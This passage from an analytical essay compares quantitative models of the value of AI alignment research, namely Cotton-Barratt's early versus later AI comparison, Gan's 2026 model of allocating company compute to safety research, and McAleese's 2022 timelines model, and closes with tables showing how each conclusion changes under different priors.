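That is true of the widths, but different default shares could matter more. Early AI would probably resemble present systems, so someone might give present methods a 90% chance of being enough for early AI but only a 50% chance for later AI. Using these as the default shares leaves middle shares of 10% and 50%, which reduces the result from 3.3 to 0.66 and makes work on later AI more valuable.

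The people who supplied estimates disagree by even more. The result ranges from 0.12 with all the lowest estimates to 153 with all the highest. The medians are also more than ten years old. If the two periods were now equally likely, early work would be 15 times as valuable under the same model.

Unlike the direct-value model, in which an extra year of work leaves everyone else's effort unchanged, the growth model assumes that work attracts attention and new researchers. A field that has done 1% more work so far will therefore always have done 1% more. With logarithmic returns, that 1% adds the same chance of success whenever AI arrives, so R cancels and the comparison depends instead on how much work each problem has already received. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, which makes work on later AI about one and a half times as valuable as work on earlier AI.

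The claim that the arrival date doesn't matter depends on a flat prior. With the matched normal prior, a 1% increase is worth 80% as much at 1,000 researcher-years as at 10,000, and later work becomes 1.9 times as valuable. If the median difficulty is 1,000,000 with the same spread, later work becomes 4.7 times as valuable.

Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models. He tentatively favoured more attention to early AI, and concluded more firmly that neither kind of work is better by several orders of magnitude. The firmer conclusion holds for broad priors but not for the narrow one in the table, where later work is about 120 times as valuable even in the direct-value model. He warned that a different rate of diminishing returns could substantially change the results.

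### A model without a difficulty threshold

Some models have no amount of work at which alignment is solved. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), safety research gradually reduces danger while AI becomes more capable. An AI company initially spends 50% of its computing power, or compute, on research on more capable models, 5% on safety research and 45% on serving customers. The hazard is the monthly probability of a catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI, given that one has not happened yet.

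Safety research builds a stock of knowledge S, which multiplies the hazard by e^(−S). Adding ln 2, or about 0.693, to S halves every later hazard. At the starting shares, the company adds 0.086 to S each month, so the hazard at a given level of capability halves about every eight months.

Half of this learning happens without any dedicated compute, for example when the company studies models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Doubling that share from 5% to 10% raises the rate of learning by 21% of its starting value, and doubling it again adds another 29% of that starting value. Each doubling therefore reduces log-hazard by more than the one before, whereas Hazem's calculator assumes the same reduction for every doubling.

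The learning rate of 0.086 is the nearest counterpart to the difficulty prior. Gan derived it from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which full-speed development takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. He assumed that a 12-month pause at the start would lower this chance to 40%. Someone who thinks alignment is harder would expect the pause to reduce the risk by less, which implies a lower learning rate. Because the rate is a single number, it doesn't reflect uncertainty about difficulty.

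Gan compares taking extra safety compute from customers with taking it from capability research. Taking it from customers makes their service worse during development but delays nothing. Taking it from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate, but customers wait longer for the finished system. They lose more from the delay if they could use a large share of the company's compute once development ends. Gan therefore calculates a break-even share, above which the extra compute should come from customers and below which it should come from capability research.

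In the main calculation, the regulator allows customers to lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during development. If all the extra safety compute comes from customers' share and most of it comes early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. The break-even point is a customer share of 63.5%. Customers would have 95% if they could use all the compute that capability research frees, so the extra safety compute should come from them in that case. Capability research should also contribute if customers could use no more than their original 45%.

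| Assumption | Chance of catastrophe when customers pay | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|
| Main calculation | 51.0% | 63.5% |
| The pause would lower the chance to 30% | 43.2% | 64.5% |
| The pause would lower the chance to 50% | 58.1% | 62.0% |
| Full-speed development has a 25% chance of catastrophe | 13.8% | 63.5% |

The judgment about the pause changes the remaining danger considerably but barely changes the conclusion about who should pay. A lower starting danger doesn't change that conclusion at all, because it shrinks the benefit of both sources by the same factor. A default share in the threshold model cancels in the same way when comparing two methods of reducing the same risk.

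The absolute benefit changes with the starting risk, but less than proportionally. Suppose safety already receives 14.8% of compute, the most that customers can fund at a constant rate. The paper's figures imply that moving one more percentage point from customers to safety lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 1.4 points if full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending badly, and by 0.57 points if it has a 25% chance. The starting risk falls by a factor of three, but the benefit falls by a factor of only 2.4. At higher levels of danger, removing one source of hazard helps less because another is more likely to cause a catastrophe anyway.

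Very slow learning can change the funding decision. If the learning rate is a tenth of the original and the underlying hazards are the same, the break-even share is 38.2%, so customers should pay even if they could use at most 45% after development. Slowing capability research then does less good, because the company spends longer with dangerous systems and learns little in the extra time.

Changing the assumed returns matters more than varying the learning rate over its moderate range. If the dedicated half of learning grew with the 0.2 power of the safety share instead of the square root, the break-even share would be 95%. If nine tenths of learning needed no dedicated compute, the break-even share would be 116%, and capability research would be the better source of compute no matter how much customers could use. Assumptions unrelated to alignment can also change the decision in the same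 direction. This happens if capability research starts with more than 64% of compute, and Gan cites accounts in which Anthropic spent at least 73% on uses other than paying customers in the first half of 2026.

### Choosing without a prior

Gan also asks what a regulator should do before knowing how safety research works. He considers 13 possibilities, which he calls technologies. They include slower or faster learning, knowledge that loses value as models become stronger, danger that continues after development ends, and safety research that also makes AI more capable.

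The regulator assigns no probabilities to these 13 cases. It considers only fixed compute shares that stay within the limits on lost services and delay in every case. For each choice of shares, Gan calculates the regret in each case, which is how much higher the chance of catastrophe is than with the best shares for that case. The regulator then picks the shares whose largest regret is smallest.

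If customers can use all the compute that development frees, the chosen rule gives safety 14.5% and leaves capability research at 50%. Some of the results are:

| Possibility | Chance of catastrophe | Regret (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Learning 1.5 times as fast | 30.7% | 0.00 |
| Main calculation | 58.1% | 0.00 |
| Learning half as fast | 88.4% | 0.00 |
| Learning a quarter as fast | 96.8% | 0.00 |
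| Safety research also advances capability | 58.7% | 5.44 |

A rule that is best in every case is also best on average, whatever probabilities someone gives those cases. The regulator therefore needs no prior to choose among the first four rows, but does need one to predict the danger. Someone certain that learning was 1.5 times as fast would expect a 31% chance of catastrophe, someone certain that it was a quarter as fast would expect 97%, and someone who thought the two equally likely would expect 64%.

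In the ten cases where safety research doesn't advance capability, the loss from not knowing the technology is at most 0.28 percentage points across all the budgets and assumptions about customers. Where safety research does advance capability, customers lose less under the rule than expected because development finishes sooner, and a regulator who knew this could have spent more on safety.

The choice of the 13 cases still acts partly as a prior. No case lowers the learning rate alone to a tenth of the original, although the funding decision can change at that level. The cases also hold fixed the returns to safety compute and the value of customer services, which both have large effects on that decision. Differences in regret look small when catastrophe is almost certain under every rule. The result shows that a regulator can leave much uncertainty about learning speed unresolved, but only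 within the possibilities considered.

### Assuming steady progress

An earlier model, in McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), made a much simpler assumption about how research reduces risk. McAleese estimated a 50% chance that superintelligent AI created that year would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. This was a rough compromise between a risk of 90% or more with no alignment work and Ord's estimate of 10% for this century, which already allows for a large effort. McAleese guessed that each year of research would lower the risk by one percentage point, so solving alignment would take about fifty years.

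He recognised that returns might diminish as researchers solved the easier problems. But he expected the field to grow and its experiments to become more relevant as AI improved, and guessed that the combined effect would be "roughly linear". He added that progress would be linear on average even if it was uneven. But the average over fifty years doesn't show what one more year would add at any particular time. Similarly, dividing a field's success by its headcount gives the average contribution per researcher, which doesn't show what one more researcher would add.

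The baseline prior also starts with a 50% risk at 10,000 researcher-years. The next table compares steady progress with that prior, first for a field that stays at 1,000 researchers and then for one whose cumulative work grows by 9.6% a year:

| Years from the start | Risk with steady progress | Baseline prior, constant field | Baseline prior, growing field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
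| 10 | 40% | 42% | 40% |
| 50 | 0% | 31% | 0% |

With a field of constant size, the yearly gain starts at 1.0 percentage points and falls to 0.2 after fifty years. The growing field keeps yearly progress steady because a constant percentage increase in cumulative work adds the same amount on the logarithmic scale each year. This requires growth from about 920 researchers to about 92,000. Even with steady yearly progress, the value of one more researcher-year falls from 1.09 in 100,000 at the start to about a hundredth of that at the end.

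McAleese used the estimate to ask whether delaying superintelligent AI would make the world safer. Delay gives alignment researchers more time, but it also exposes humanity for longer to dangers that an aligned AI might prevent. He estimated the added risk from natural disasters, nuclear war and environmental damage at 0.003 percentage points a year, about 1/300 of the expected gain from research.

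This comparison survives large changes in the prior. For a field with 1,000 researchers and 10,000 researcher-years of past work, a year's delay adds 2.1 points if the assumed difficulty spans two orders of magnitude and 0.5 points if it spans eight. At the baseline width, the gain falls below 0.003 points only if the default and impossible shares together exceed 99.7%.

The case for delay is weaker when weighed against dangers from other new technologies, such as engineered pandemics, which McAleese put at about 8% over the century. If a year's delay added a hundredth of that risk, or 0.08 percentage points, delay would stop being worthwhile once the default and impossible shares together exceeded about 92%. If both shares were zero and the field stayed the same size, delay would stop being worthwhile after about 125 years. He also expected diminishing returns to make very long delays unwise.

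### Conclusions against changes of prior

The next table shows how each conclusion holds up under four changes to the prior. The analysis of funding for safety compute has no difficulty prior, so its entries use the nearest equivalents: the effect of a pause in place of width, the starting danger in place of the default share, very slow learning in place of the impossible share, and the returns to safety compute in place of tail shape.

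| Conclusion | Width | Default share | Impossible share | Tail shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more researcher adds less than the average researcher | Holds if R is more than 2.7 times the lower bound | No effect | No effect if the range stays the same | Holds for broad, smooth priors but can fail for narrow ones |
| An alignment career has a large absolute value | Four times smaller at eight orders than at two | Value falls in proportion | Value falls in proportion | Small effect near the median, very large far from it |
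| Work on early AI is about three times as valuable, if it attracts no further work | Cancels if the same in both cases | Cancels if the same, but 90% for early AI and 50% for later AI reverses it | Cancels if the same in both cases | 2.6 times with the matched normal, zero if the early total is below the lower bound |
| Work on later AI is about 1.5 times as valuable, if work attracts more work | Cancels if the same in both cases | Cancels if the same in both cases | Cancels if the same in both cases | 1.9 times with the matched normal |
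| Customers should fund safety if they can use all the freed compute | Holds | No effect | Holds at a tenth of the learning rate | Can fail if returns are much weaker |
| Delaying AI is worth the added risk from nature, war and environmental damage | Holds from two to eight orders | Holds up to about 99.7% | Holds up to about 99.7% | Holds with the matched normal, fails if the field stays below the lower bound |
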